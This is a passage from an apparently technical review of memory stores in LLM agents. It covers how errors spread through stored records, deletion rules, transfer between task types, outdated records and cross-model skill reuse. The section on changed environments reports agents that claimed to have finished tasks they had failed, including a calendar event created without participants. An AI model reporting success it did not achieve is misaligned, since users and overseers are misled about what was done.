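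The strict check needs the correct answer to every task, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. Its results therefore show what careful human review could achieve, not what an agent could achieve unaided.

### How an error spreads

Xiong and colleagues use the term *error propagation* for the spread of mistakes from one stored record to the next. A hypothetical calculation shows how it can pull down even an agent that starts with a perfect store. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks when it retrieves a correct record and on 30% when it retrieves a wrong one. If a share *q* of the records is correct, its success rate is

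$$s = 0.3 + 0.5\,q$$

With *q* = 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time. If the harness stores every attempt, 20% of the first new records are wrong. Retrieving them lowers the success rate, so later records are wrong more often. As the new records come to outnumber the original ones, *q* approaches *s*, and the equation then gives *s* = 0.6, which is 20 points below the initial success rate.

A perfect filter would keep success at 80%. A judge that accepts all the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones makes the share of correct records

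$$q = \frac{s}{s + 0.5\,(1 - s)}$$

and success settles at about 72%. Real agents retrieve several records at once and choose them by similarity, so the figures are only illustrative, but a leaky filter clearly recovers part of the loss.

To see the effect in a real system, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples for each task but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Under every storage policy, the agent did worse with its own paths almost from the start. The gap kept widening when the harness stored every attempt or relied on the model judge. Under the strict check, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths. Correct paths may not be the easiest for the model to learn from, which would fit the earlier finding that reasoning models often did better with solutions they had written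 themselves.

Errors in the original records also hurt performance. When the researchers added random noise to the driving agent's starting store and then left the store fixed, performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. No new errors could enter the store, so the agent must have been reproducing those already there.

The same experiment showed that a larger store isn't necessarily better. With the correct paths substituted, the agent did about as well with only the records the model judge had accepted as with the much larger full store, so many records evidently added nothing.

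### Correct records that do not help

A correct record can also be a poor example. Suppose one question asks how many patients received aspirin last year, and another asks how many received it on two separate occasions. The questions are almost identical, so their embeddings are close, but the code for the second has to count doses for each patient before it counts patients. Xiong and colleagues use the term *misaligned experience replay* for cases like this, where the record's input matches the new task but its solution is of limited use or misleading.

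They looked for these cases by examining which records a deletion rule removed, expecting it to remove unhelpful records first. In the health-record tasks, the deleted records had inputs about as similar to the new task as the kept records did, but their outputs were much less similar to what the agent produced. The other two agents showed similar results. This fits the idea that the agent found little to follow in the deleted records and had to rely on its own reasoning. It doesn't show that the mismatch caused the failures, because a hard question could make the agent both depart from the record and fail.

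*Hippo* (2026) describes a clearer case, from tasks on a copy of the software site GitLab. One task asked for the user's repositories with more than 100 stars. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer and wrote a lesson advising the agent to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. The agent then retrieved this lesson on three related tasks whose answers were real repositories. It returned "N/A" and failed each task in all eight attempts.

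A filter that checks only the final answer would have accepted the original attempt. In a later version of the system, the writer could no longer see the correct answers, and the system excluded lucky successes from the comparison it learns from. The new lesson was to open the agent's list of projects, sort them by stars and verify the counts. The agent then solved the same three tasks in every attempt. Because both changes were made together, it's unclear which one mattered.

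*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, points out that most systems give agents retrieved records without testing whether the recorded actions and assumptions still hold. That test is needed even when a record resembles the new task and comes from a past success.

### Deleting records by how useful they proved

A system can find such records afterwards, because each new task provides evidence about the records the agent retrieved for it. Xiong and colleagues tested a deletion rule that needs no extra labels, since the judge already scores every task. The rule deletes a record if

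$$f \ge n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f} \Phi_m \le \beta$$

where *f* is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, and Φ is the judge's score for each task that retrieved it. The minimum *n* protects records with too little evidence against them, and *β* is the lowest acceptable average. This average resembles the score *Q* that Sarukkai and colleagues use to choose among trajectories.

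For health records with the strict check, *n* was 5 and *β* was 0.7. If the agent has retrieved a record for six tasks and solved four of them, the average is 0.67, so the rule deletes the record. With the model judge, *β* was 0.3, so the record would stay. A threshold of 0.7 is high for an agent that solves about 40% of its tasks, and the average, like *Q*, penalizes records of hard tasks. Yet 784 records remained at the end, presumably because the agent had retrieved most of them too few times for the rule to apply.

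A simpler rule, applied every 200 or 300 tasks, deletes records that the agent retrieved no more than once in that period. For health records, it deletes only those the agent did not retrieve at all. The researchers also tried both rules together. The table gives success rates in percent, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Agent and judge | No deletion | Rarely used records | Unhelpful records | Both rules |
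|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, strict | 38.9 (1,012) | 39.0 (302) | 42.7 (784) | 42.9 (248) |
| Driving, strict | 50.9 (1,178) | 50.9 (467) | 51.8 (846) | 49.8 (323) |
| Intrusion, strict | 63.3 (860) | 61.8 (148) | 67.7 (755) | 63.5 (82) |
| Health records, model | 31.4 (1,881) | 30.3 (379) | 32.0 (1,818) | 29.5 (377) |
| Driving, model | 37.0 (1,161) | 36.4 (426) | 34.0 (1,019) | 35.6 (372) |
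| Intrusion, model | 60.7 (1,083) | 59.6 (163) | 53.1 (1,115) | 53.8 (160) |

Deleting rarely used records removed between 60% and 85% of the store but lowered success by less than 2 points in every case. With the strict check, deleting unhelpful records raised success by about 4 points on health records and on intrusion detection, and by 1 point on driving. Applying both deletion rules produced the smallest store every time. For intrusion detection, 82 records worked as well as 860.

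### Why a poor judge makes deletion harmful

With the model judge, deleting unhelpful records lowered success on intrusion detection from 60.7% to 53.1%, or about 90 more failures in 1,200 tasks. The judge had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct using only that answer and the traffic measurements the agent had received. If it couldn't tell two kinds of attack apart, it would approve wrong answers and reject right ones, and the rule would then delete good records because the right answers that followed them had been rejected.

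The store sizes support this explanation. The store ended up larger with deletion (1,115 records) than without it (1,083), so the judge must have accepted more answers in the run where fewer were right. When the judge decides which records are kept, the agent can drift towards answers that the judge accepts, even when they are wrong.

Xiong and colleagues suggest training the judge on the specific task. Using a better model may not be enough. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) treats a model's grades as a kind of reward, because they determine which records an agent later trusts. In its tests, regrading the records with a stronger model, or one from a different family, did not automatically repair the store. A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Deleting a faulty record also leaves in place any later records that copied it.

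### When deletion makes little difference

The gains from careful deletion come from agents that fail often. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld, where it solved about 86 of 100 tasks without any records. Storing every attempt, including failures, raised this to 97.5. Limiting the store to 50 records worked about as well, with no measurable difference between deleting the oldest records first and scoring them by features such as success, age and redundancy.

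Reddy then deliberately polluted the store by adding three failed attempts at the same task after each real record, so that 75% of the store was noise. In the store without deletion, the share of retrieved records that were relevant successes fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, even though its retrieved records were on average the closest matches to the new task. The failed attempts had the same task descriptions as the real records, so a search by similarity could not separate them.

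The agent solved 95 of 100 tasks with the polluted store, compared with 97 under the best deletion rule and 88 without any records. These results come from a single run, and the gap between 95 and 97 could easily be due to chance. Each record included its outcome, which may have helped the model ignore the failures, and a model that solves most tasks unaided has less need to copy. The health-record agent, by contrast, solved only 16.9% of its tasks with the fixed store.

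Small stores may also need little pruning. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) uses records to predict an agent's next action so that the system can run faster. Penalising unhelpful and redundant records raised its prediction accuracy on ALFWorld only from 40.0% to 40.4%. The store held only hundreds of records, and one of the penalties could also suppress useful ones. The experiment measured predictions of single actions, so it is weak evidence about success on whole tasks.

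### When the tasks change

An agent's work may change over time, leaving its store full of records for tasks it no longer does. To simulate this, Xiong and colleagues sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group after another. The agents did nearly as well as when the tasks came in mixed order. With the strict check and no deletion, the driving agent did better than in mixed order. On the health-record tasks, deleting both unhelpful and rarely used records worked better than deleting only unhelpful ones. Deleting rarely used records clears out those from a group that has ended.

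This test is fairly mild because the agent soon has records to retrieve from a new group once it begins, and the old records remain correct for the tasks they came from. A harder case is one where the task looks the same but the right way to do it has changed.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a reversal in which old procedures stopped working, using simple programs in place of a language model. While those procedures failed, an agent that kept every record succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no records. An agent that replaced an old record only after a new success also succeeded 21.0% of the time, because it kept using the outdated record until then.

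Their analysis gives a condition for when a store does more harm than good. Let *ξ* be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated record, *η* the probability that it follows the record, and *b* the gain from records that are still valid. Keeping every record is worse than having none when

$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

If an agent retrieves an outdated record 60% of the time and follows it 70% of the time, it loses 42 points, and the valid records must add at least that much to compensate. Experience-following makes *η* large. An agent that copies more faithfully gains more from a good store and loses more from an outdated one.

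Deletion by average usefulness reacts slowly to such a change, because a record's old successes keep counting in its favour. With a threshold of 0.7, a record with 20 successes would survive eight failures in a row and be deleted after the ninth. Zhou and colleagues' system instead withdraws a record when its recent success rate falls below 34%, provided that there are at least three outcomes to judge by. With this rule, the simulated agent succeeded 95.0% of the time during the reversal. The system keeps withdrawn records in an archive that the agent doesn't search.

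## Why does a method that worked on one kind of task fail on another?

A record of a successful attempt can mislead an agent even when its environment hasn't changed. In ALFWorld, an agent can complete "put some bowl on fridge" in three steps: take the bowl, go to the fridge and place the bowl. "Put a clean bowl in fridge" also requires washing the bowl at a sink, which a record of the simpler task doesn't include. A search for similar tasks can easily return that record because the two instructions are nearly identical.

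Hu, Long and Wang (2026) observed this failure in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*. Their agent retrieved a record of placing a bowl, found a bowl on a dining table, and reasoned that the bowl must be clean because the table was a clean surface. It put the bowl in the fridge unwashed and failed. An agent that had only records of cleaning tasks washed the bowl first and succeeded.

The agent searched with BM25, a word-matching score that can rank the wrong record first. Suppose a store holds 400 records, half of them about cleaning, and that "clean" occurs in 200 records, "bowl" in 20 and "fridge" in 40. Taking the natural logarithm of 400 divided by each count gives the words weights of 0.69, 3.00 and 2.30. If the task is to put a clean bowl in the fridge, a record of putting a bowl in the fridge scores about 5.3, and only a record with all three words would score higher. A record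 of putting a clean cup in the fridge scores about 3.0. The record with the matching objects ranks above the one with the matching procedure because "clean", the word that determines the procedure, is the most common of the three.

### Measuring transfer

Hu and colleagues ran an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model on 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, adding every episode to the same store. They then tested it on 100 separate tasks of each kind. On ALFWorld, the simpler tasks were to place an object, and the harder ones were to clean an object before placing it. On BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, the simpler tasks were to go to an object, pick one up or open a door, and the harder ones were to find an object. Without memory, the agent solved 95% of the simpler tasks and 54% of the harder ones on ALFWorld, and 70% and 49% on BabyAI.

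Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on a later kind of task. If an agent practises task A and then task B, forward transfer is its success rate on B minus that of an agent that practised only B:

$$\text{FWT}(A \to B) = \text{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to A \to B) - \text{Acc}_B(\varnothing \to B)$$

Here Acc is the success rate on the test tasks and ∅ is the empty store from which each agent starts. Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on the earlier kind of task:

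$$\text{BWT}(A \to B) = \text{Acc}_A(\varnothing \to A \to B) - \text{Acc}_A(\varnothing \to A)$$

When backward transfer is negative, the agent has become worse at A, even though the records of A are still in the store.

An average may not show where the change occurs, so Hu and colleagues also separated the test tasks that the agent solved without memory from those it failed. For the ALFWorld cleaning tasks, the agent solved 54 cases without memory and failed 46.

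### From simpler tasks to harder ones

The table shows success rates in percent on the harder tasks for agents that stored either whole trajectories or about three distilled lessons per episode.

| Benchmark | Stored form | No memory | Practice on harder tasks only | Simpler tasks first | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Whole trajectories | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Distilled lessons | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
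| BabyAI | Whole trajectories | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI | Distilled lessons | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |

With whole trajectories on ALFWorld, success rose by 4.6 points on the cases that the agent could solve without memory and fell by 26.1 points on the others. Weighting the two changes by the size of each group gives the overall result:

$$0.54 \times 4.6 + 0.46 \times (-26.1) \approx 2.5 - 12.0 = -9.5$$

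The whole loss therefore comes from the hard cases, about 12 of 46. On BabyAI, the changes were −2.0 and −12.7 points, and the hard cases again account for most of the loss. Hu and colleagues explain that an agent tends to solve the cases it can already handle no matter what it retrieves, but depends on the retrieved record for the others.

Negative forward transfer is measured against an agent that has records of the right kind of task, so an agent that shows it can still do better than one without memory. On ALFWorld, the two forms of memory ended at 71% and 72%, far above the 54% without memory. Simpler tasks reduced the large advantage that whole trajectories had, while lessons started lower and caught up. Only whole trajectories on BabyAI ended below the agent without memory, at 46% against 49%, and that gap of three tasks in 100 could be due to chance.

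Two features of the experiment probably made the losses larger than they would be in a more careful system. The store included failed episodes, which hurt performance in earlier experiments. The agent also retrieved only one record per task, compared with six for Sarukkai and colleagues' household agent, so a record of the wrong kind completely replaced a useful one. The results are averages of only two runs, each with one pair of tasks per benchmark.

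In one published case, an agent given whole trajectories had to clean a cloth. It put a towel in a sink and took it out again, but never gave the command to clean it. An agent given lessons succeeded after it retrieved the advice that cleaning works only at a cleaning station. That advice must have come from a cleaning episode, so the second agent may have succeeded because its search found the right kind of task, rather than because the lessons were more abstract than whole trajectories.

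### From harder tasks to simpler ones

Experience did less harm in the other direction. After practice on cleaning, the agent's success at placing objects on ALFWorld fell by 0.5 points with whole trajectories and 2.5 points with lessons. On BabyAI, forward transfer was +7.0 and +7.5, respectively.

An agent that copies a record of an earlier task can fail when the record lacks steps the new task needs. A record of cleaning a bowl and putting it in the fridge includes every step needed to put a bowl in the fridge, so an agent that copies it for the simpler task wastes a few moves at the sink but still succeeds. A record of only putting a bowl in the fridge leaves out the cleaning, so an agent that copies it when the bowl must also be cleaned fails.

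But the evidence for this explanation is limited. The agent already solved 95% of the placing tasks without memory, which left little room for any change except a large loss. On BabyAI, practice on the simpler tasks alone lowered success from 70% to 64.0% with whole trajectories and 65.5% with lessons. Adding experience from the harder tasks raised it to 71.0% and 73.0% respectively, so most of the measured gain made up for the earlier loss.

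Reusing a method on harder tasks need not cause problems if the procedure stays the same. *SkillCraft* (2026) had agents save pieces of code while solving tasks at one difficulty level and reuse them at another level within the same family of tasks. The code typically ran without errors 97 to 100% of the time. But code can run without errors and still not solve the task, and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* that the SkillCraft tasks are designed to suit this kind of reuse.

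### How new records crowd out old ones

Learning a new kind of task can also make an agent worse at an old one. Hu and colleagues tested a memory store that kept each lesson as a separate entry with a description of when to use it, and the agent retrieved the three closest entries. On BabyAI, the agent found objects in 47.0% of tests after practising the simpler tasks first, compared with 32.0% after practising only finding objects. This 15.0-point gain was the largest forward transfer in the study, but the agent did better without memory, at 49%.

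Meanwhile, success on the simpler tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, also below the 70% reached without memory. The harness still had all the old records, but its searches returned the new lessons instead.

Finding an object in BabyAI means searching room after room in much the same way each time, so 200 episodes produced hundreds of nearly identical lessons. In a store built only from these tasks, 88.5% of test tasks retrieved the same top entry, which explains why practice on finding objects alone worked so badly and why the more varied lessons from the simpler tasks helped. But once the repetitive lessons filled the store, they were also retrieved for tasks about doors and objects, where the older lessons would have been more useful.

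When the lessons from each episode stayed together in one entry, the agent gained 9.0 points on the new tasks and lost nothing on the old ones, so the trade-off depends on how the store divides its contents. Some crowding out also occurred with whole trajectories. An agent that learned to clean objects and then practiced placing them lost 5.5 points on the cleaning tasks.

*LifeMem* (2026) found a similar problem with Synapse, the computer-using agent described earlier, which retrieved irrelevant trajectories as it accumulated records of more tasks. But Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Transfer Learning* that coding agents did better on average as their memory store grew and covered more kinds of programming work.

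### Four kinds of mismatch

A missing step is one of several ways in which a successful record can fail to fit a new task.

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The new task needs an action that the record lacks | The agent puts an unwashed bowl in the fridge |
| Changed goal | The recorded actions still work but lead to the wrong result | The agent follows a procedure for the opposite goal |
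| Changed environment | Commands or facts in the record no longer hold | A calendar service has renamed the field for participants |
| Different model | The record suits the model that produced it, but not the model that reads it | A small model omits checks that a larger one makes without being told |

Models can also miss steps on single-answer problems. One reasoning model copied the digit sums from an old solution and ignored the requirement that the last digit be even. Coding agents may face several mismatches at once, because software projects can differ in their tools and languages as well as their goals.

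### A changed goal

A record of a task with the opposite goal can do more harm than a record with a missing step. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that used a memory of concrete procedures on a group of ScienceWorld tasks about finding living things. It retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly, scoring −100 with one underlying model and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved the task.

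Adding links between opposed procedures made the search also return a warning and a record for the correct goal. This raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 with links placed by hand, and to 96.7 with links created by a rule. The search found the right warning in all three trap tasks, but success still depended on whether the model followed it.

Goals can also differ in less obvious ways. An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a PDF-handling skill that agents had refined for one job role. People in one role wanted material for executive summaries, while people in the other wanted data to analyse. The refined skill helped in the role it was refined for but lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other.

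Some agents cope with a changed goal. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a shopping procedure for finding the cheapest item in each category and adding up the prices. One task then offered a $5 discount on a certain pair of items. The cheapest items cost $8 together, and the discounted pair cost $7. The model chose the discounted pair with and without the procedure in its prompt. Cao tested four such mismatches in 32 runs, and no run produced the error that following the procedure would have caused.

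In an earlier trial, the same model spent $36.80 with the procedure and the correct $20.00 without it, but follow-up tests found no consistent cause. Cao therefore distinguishes between a mismatch, an error, and an error that the memory caused. Showing that the memory caused an error requires at least a comparison with the same task without memory. The memory did no harm in the 32 runs, which fits the pattern that Hu and colleagues found, since the model could also solve these tasks unaided. Each prompt stated all the necessary facts, and Cao ran each combination only once.

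### A changed environment

Small changes to an environment can make a large store of successful records harmful. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* describes an experiment on ALFWorld with successful trajectories that used an older command format. Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, solved 20.1% of 134 tasks with ten of these trajectories in its prompt and 72.4% without them. Larger or newer models also did worse with the trajectories, with Qwen2.5-72B falling from 87.3% to 69.4% and GPT-5.4-mini from 78.4% to 59.7%.

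Outdated commands in the records hurt the smallest model more than the length of the prompts, which were about 15,400 tokens long. Cutting the records to about 2,000 tokens raised its success rate only to 23.1%. Rewriting the outdated commands, which changed 19 of 877 lines (about 2%), raised it to 82.1%. New trajectories in the current format gave 79.9%. The old records failed as examples because of these commands, even though they described the right procedure for the right kind of task.

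An outdated record is harder to detect when the environment accepts the old command. *Experience Rot* used services that changed without warning. In one example, a calendar had renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". The agent had succeeded with the old name before and used it again, even though the current tool definition listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and created an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

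In these experiments with six models, when the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents with no experience succeeded on 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience on all of them, and agents with outdated experience on 23%. For example, a priority might be a number from 1 to 4, with 1 the highest in one version and 4 the highest in the other. An agent can't infer the direction from the range, so its experience helps until the meaning changes.

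Complete documentation allowed agents without experience to succeed on 88 to 100% of tasks, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded on only 26 to 49%. Agents with any experience, valid or outdated, searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of the 348 failures with outdated experience and complete documentation, the agent reported that it had finished the task.

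These agents copied the old call even though they had or could get the correct information, whereas Cao's model used the facts in its prompt and avoided the error. This is probably because an agent can copy an old call word for word, while Cao's shopping procedure was general advice that the model had to apply to a new list of prices.

A record may also not show which details will change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studied agents that write scripts to play interactive, multi-level puzzle games. The agents wrote values that were correct on one level into their scripts as fixed numbers, then reused them on the next level, where they were wrong. The record of the first level could not reveal the mistake, because the values were correct there. In two runs, the agent fixed the problem by making the value a parameter that it had to supply each time it ran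 the script.

Whether experience from one environment helps in another can depend mostly on the environment where it is reused. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), memory from each of three other benchmarks raised success on SWE-bench but lowered it on AppWorld. The experiment did not show what in the memory caused either change.

### A different model

A record can fit the task and the environment but still not suit the model that reads it. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B lessons from its own attempts at mathematics problems and, separately, from attempts by the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On 500 test problems, the small model scored 52.2% without lessons, 60.0% with its own and 50.6% with the larger model's. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its own lessons made no difference, and the larger model's lowered its score from 42.7%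 to 34.1%. On two other benchmarks, the larger model's lessons raised its score by about a point. Chang and colleagues think that lessons mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that solved it.

One such habit is doing necessary things that the instructions leave out. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang et al., 2026) tested skills that worked well for a strong agent and found that weaker agents did worse with them than with no skill in six of eight comparisons. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill, for instance, raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. The strong model inspected the files and checked its results without being told to, but the weaker ones often didn't.

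To close the gap, Lan and colleagues compared the two models' trajectories and added the missing steps to the skill. GPT-5.4-mini reached 51.5% with the revised skill. GPT-5.4 also improved, to 81.3%, so it had evidently not been performing those steps consistently. These skills were published instructions rather than records of particular attempts, but a lesson distilled from a strong model's trajectory could omit steps in the same way.

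Skills from a weak model can also make a strong one perform worse. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) had agents develop skills from their own attempts, then gave those skills to other models. A spreadsheet skill from the small Qwen-3.5-4B lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skill contained workarounds, such as writing Python commands on a single line, that helped the small model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. It also prescribed many separate diagnostic steps, which could use up Gemini's step limit.

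Losses of this size were rare. Across five benchmarks, Tang and colleagues report 56 combinations in which one model used another's skill, and the model did better with the borrowed skill than with no skill in 49 of them. Only two combinations lost more than 5 points, and both used the small model's spreadsheet skills. The same small model's mathematics skill raised Gemini's accuracy from 33.0% to 67.5%.

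Huang and colleagues also found that a skill's effect depends on which model's attempts it was distilled from. They gave six models the same spreadsheet skill, distilled from GPT-5.4's attempts, and all six improved by 1.8 to 9.5 points. A skill distilled from a much weaker model's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. In their main experiment, each model received a skill based on its own attempts, though another model often wrote the skill. A quarter of the 150 combinations still did worse than with no skill. On ALFWorld, 47% did worse, although none lost more than 3.5 points.

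Other studies from 2026 suggest that experience from another model usually helps, but less than a model's own. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on three coding benchmarks, where it averaged 51.5% without memory, 51.8% and 52.8% with memories from two other models, and 54.3% with its own. *Work2Skill* (2026) exchanged skills between GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On 64 computer tasks, each model did better with a skill from either model than with none. These skills capture how people use graphical programs, which may make them less specific to either model.

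A method also has less room to help when the model already solves most of the tasks. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a memory that a mid-sized model had developed raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 15.6 points on simulated customer service for a shop. The gain was one point on similar tasks for an airline, which Claude Opus 5 already solved nearly 90% of the time.

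Combining experience from several models may reduce the influence of any one model's habits. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, skills based on several models' attempts reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0 to 59.4% for skills based on a single model's.

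## Is it safer to keep whole trajectories or distilled lessons?

Hu and colleagues found that distilled lessons carried over to a different kind of task better than whole trajectories did, which suggests that lessons are safer to store. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Their agents' lessons helped at first but became less useful the more often a model updated them, while whole records of the same work stayed useful.

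### One distillation or hundreds

A model can distil lessons in one pass or repeatedly. Suppose an agent has 100 trajectories. In one pass, a model reads all 100 together and writes the lessons once. In repeated distillation, it reads the first four and writes some lessons, then revises those lessons as it reads each further batch of four. After 25 updates, the model has rewritten its own text many times and no longer sees the early trajectories. An agent in daily use usually has to distil repeatedly because its tasks arrive one after another. Agent Workflow Memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE can all update their lessons this way.

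Small losses add up over many updates. If each update preserves a particular detail 98% of the time, the detail has about a 60% chance of surviving 25 updates and a 2% chance of surviving 200. In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web article about the same research, Zhang argues that each update produces newly generated text that only resembles a summary. Specific facts, such as which colour or which container, are the most likely to be lost because they are the hardest to predict from the rest of the text, and the remaining text drifts towards generic advice.

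On ALFWorld, the agent scored 17 to 38 points lower with lessons from repeated updates than with lessons from a single pass over the same trajectories. On ScienceWorld, with four trajectories per update, the agent's score rose for about 20 updates and then fell until the test ended at update 100, in some settings to below the no-memory baseline. On WebShop, success with workflows from Agent Workflow Memory was 0.64 after 8 example trajectories and 0.20 after 128, the same as with no memory. Performance with whole trajectories did not decline in this way.

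Good initial lessons did not prevent the decline either. In one ALFWorld run, GPT-5.4 distilled 768 successful trajectories into ten lessons, and the small model GPT-5-nano then revised them 200 times. Qwen3.5-27B solved 19 of 48 test tasks without memory, 41 with the original lessons, and 22 with the revised ones. GPT-5-nano is much weaker than GPT-5.4, so a stronger reviser might have done less damage.

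### Failing on puzzles it had already solved

Incorrect trajectories could explain why a store performs badly, so Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a test in which every example was correct. It consists of generated grid puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven ways to change them, such as recolouring. The model has to write a program that turns the input grid into the output grid.

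The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it distil lessons from them. After a single pass over all 19, it still solved at least 18. When it instead updated its lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of failures, but the results show that it is roughly the share solved.)

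The fall from 100% exaggerates the harm. The researchers chose the 19 puzzles because the model had solved them, and some of those successes were probably lucky, so it would have missed a few on a retry even without memory. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy was 70.0% with lessons from a single pass and 55.8% with lessons from repeated updates, a gap of 14 points.

They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could often solve unaided. Without memory, it solved 58.5% of them in a single attempt. With lessons, it solved 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The 20-point loss is well outside the variation between runs of about 5 points either way. After ten rounds, the model failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs, although it had solved every one of the 33 at least once without memory.

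### Agents that look after their own lessons

A fixed update procedure might be the cause, so Zhang and colleagues also let a coding agent manage its memory freely, including inspecting, revising and deleting entries. Each model had its largest reasoning budget. The table shows accuracy in percent on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
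| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved, peaked between updates 32 and 128, and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished ahead of its no-memory baseline, GLM 5.2 matched its baseline, and the other two finished below theirs. Chance alone would produce some decline, because the peak is the highest of several measurements. GPT-5.5 fell six puzzles from its peak. GLM 5.2 solved 11 puzzles, then 22, then 11 again, which is harder to attribute to chance.

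The same caution applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, in which the researchers measured how far each had fallen from its peak by update 400. This measure can never be negative, but some of the falls were still large. ACE lost 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini. With Claude Sonnet 5, ACE lost 10 points on AppWorld, and LangMem, another of the systems, lost nothing on WebShop.

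Prompt length does not explain the decline, since padding the prompt with extra puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Rewriting the solver's instructions raised accuracy with a damaged store from 47.9% to 66.3%. The new instructions told the model to work out the rule from the puzzle's own examples first and to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

A separate experiment found a similar rise and fall. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) tested Mem0, a system that saves short notes from conversations, on 50 fixed questions. The notes raised the score by 7.1 points after 64 training dialogues but lowered it by 10.4 after 128 and 13.9 after 256. Periodically merging the notes halved their length, but the final effect was still negative. The decline also occurred without merging, so repeated merging can't be the only way a growing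 store becomes harmful.

### What went wrong in the lessons

Zhang and colleagues identify three faults. One is wrong grouping, in which the model combines tasks that do not belong together. In a run with 19 puzzles from all six families, ten rounds of updates left a single lesson in the store: take the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out what was inside. GPT-5.4 was then given a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, it wrote a short program that was correct on all ten test grids, but with the lesson it wrote one that looked for a frame and got all ten wrong.

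The model can eventually tell the families apart. When it could choose what to keep, it collected examples of all six, but only after 568 puzzles. It often merged examples from different families when it had to distil after every batch.

Distilled lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply. One ScienceWorld lesson recommended heat sources, such as lighters and ovens, for any task about changing a substance's state, which suits boiling and melting but not freezing. In the long ALFWorld run, an early lesson explained that an agent can cool or clean an object while holding it. After 200 updates, no lesson included this shortcut, and 21 of the 38 lessons began by telling the agent to light its target with the desk lamp, a step that matters in only 8 of the 48 test tasks.

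Mixing lessons from different tasks made this worse. Over a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that distilled all its experience into one store finished 203 points behind an agent that distilled each task separately. By a language model's grading of the entries, overgeneral lessons accumulated about five times as fast in the shared store, and useless ones about 20 times as fast.

The remaining problem is overfitting, where a lesson fits the examples the model has seen and little else. When every puzzle came from one family, GPT-5.4 kept solving exact repeats but failed on small variations. One ACE lesson from ALFWorld was to put a heated mug in the cabinet, though the destination in other heating tasks is a shelf or countertop.

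Scores meant to protect good lessons can also be misleading. ExpeL counts every edit to a rule as a vote for it. In one ALFWorld run, the top rule began as specific advice about examining an object with a lamp, but later edits turned it into advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which an agent would do anyway. By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions with different content. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) instead counts how many times the agent independently derived a lesson, and carries the count over when it merges lessons.

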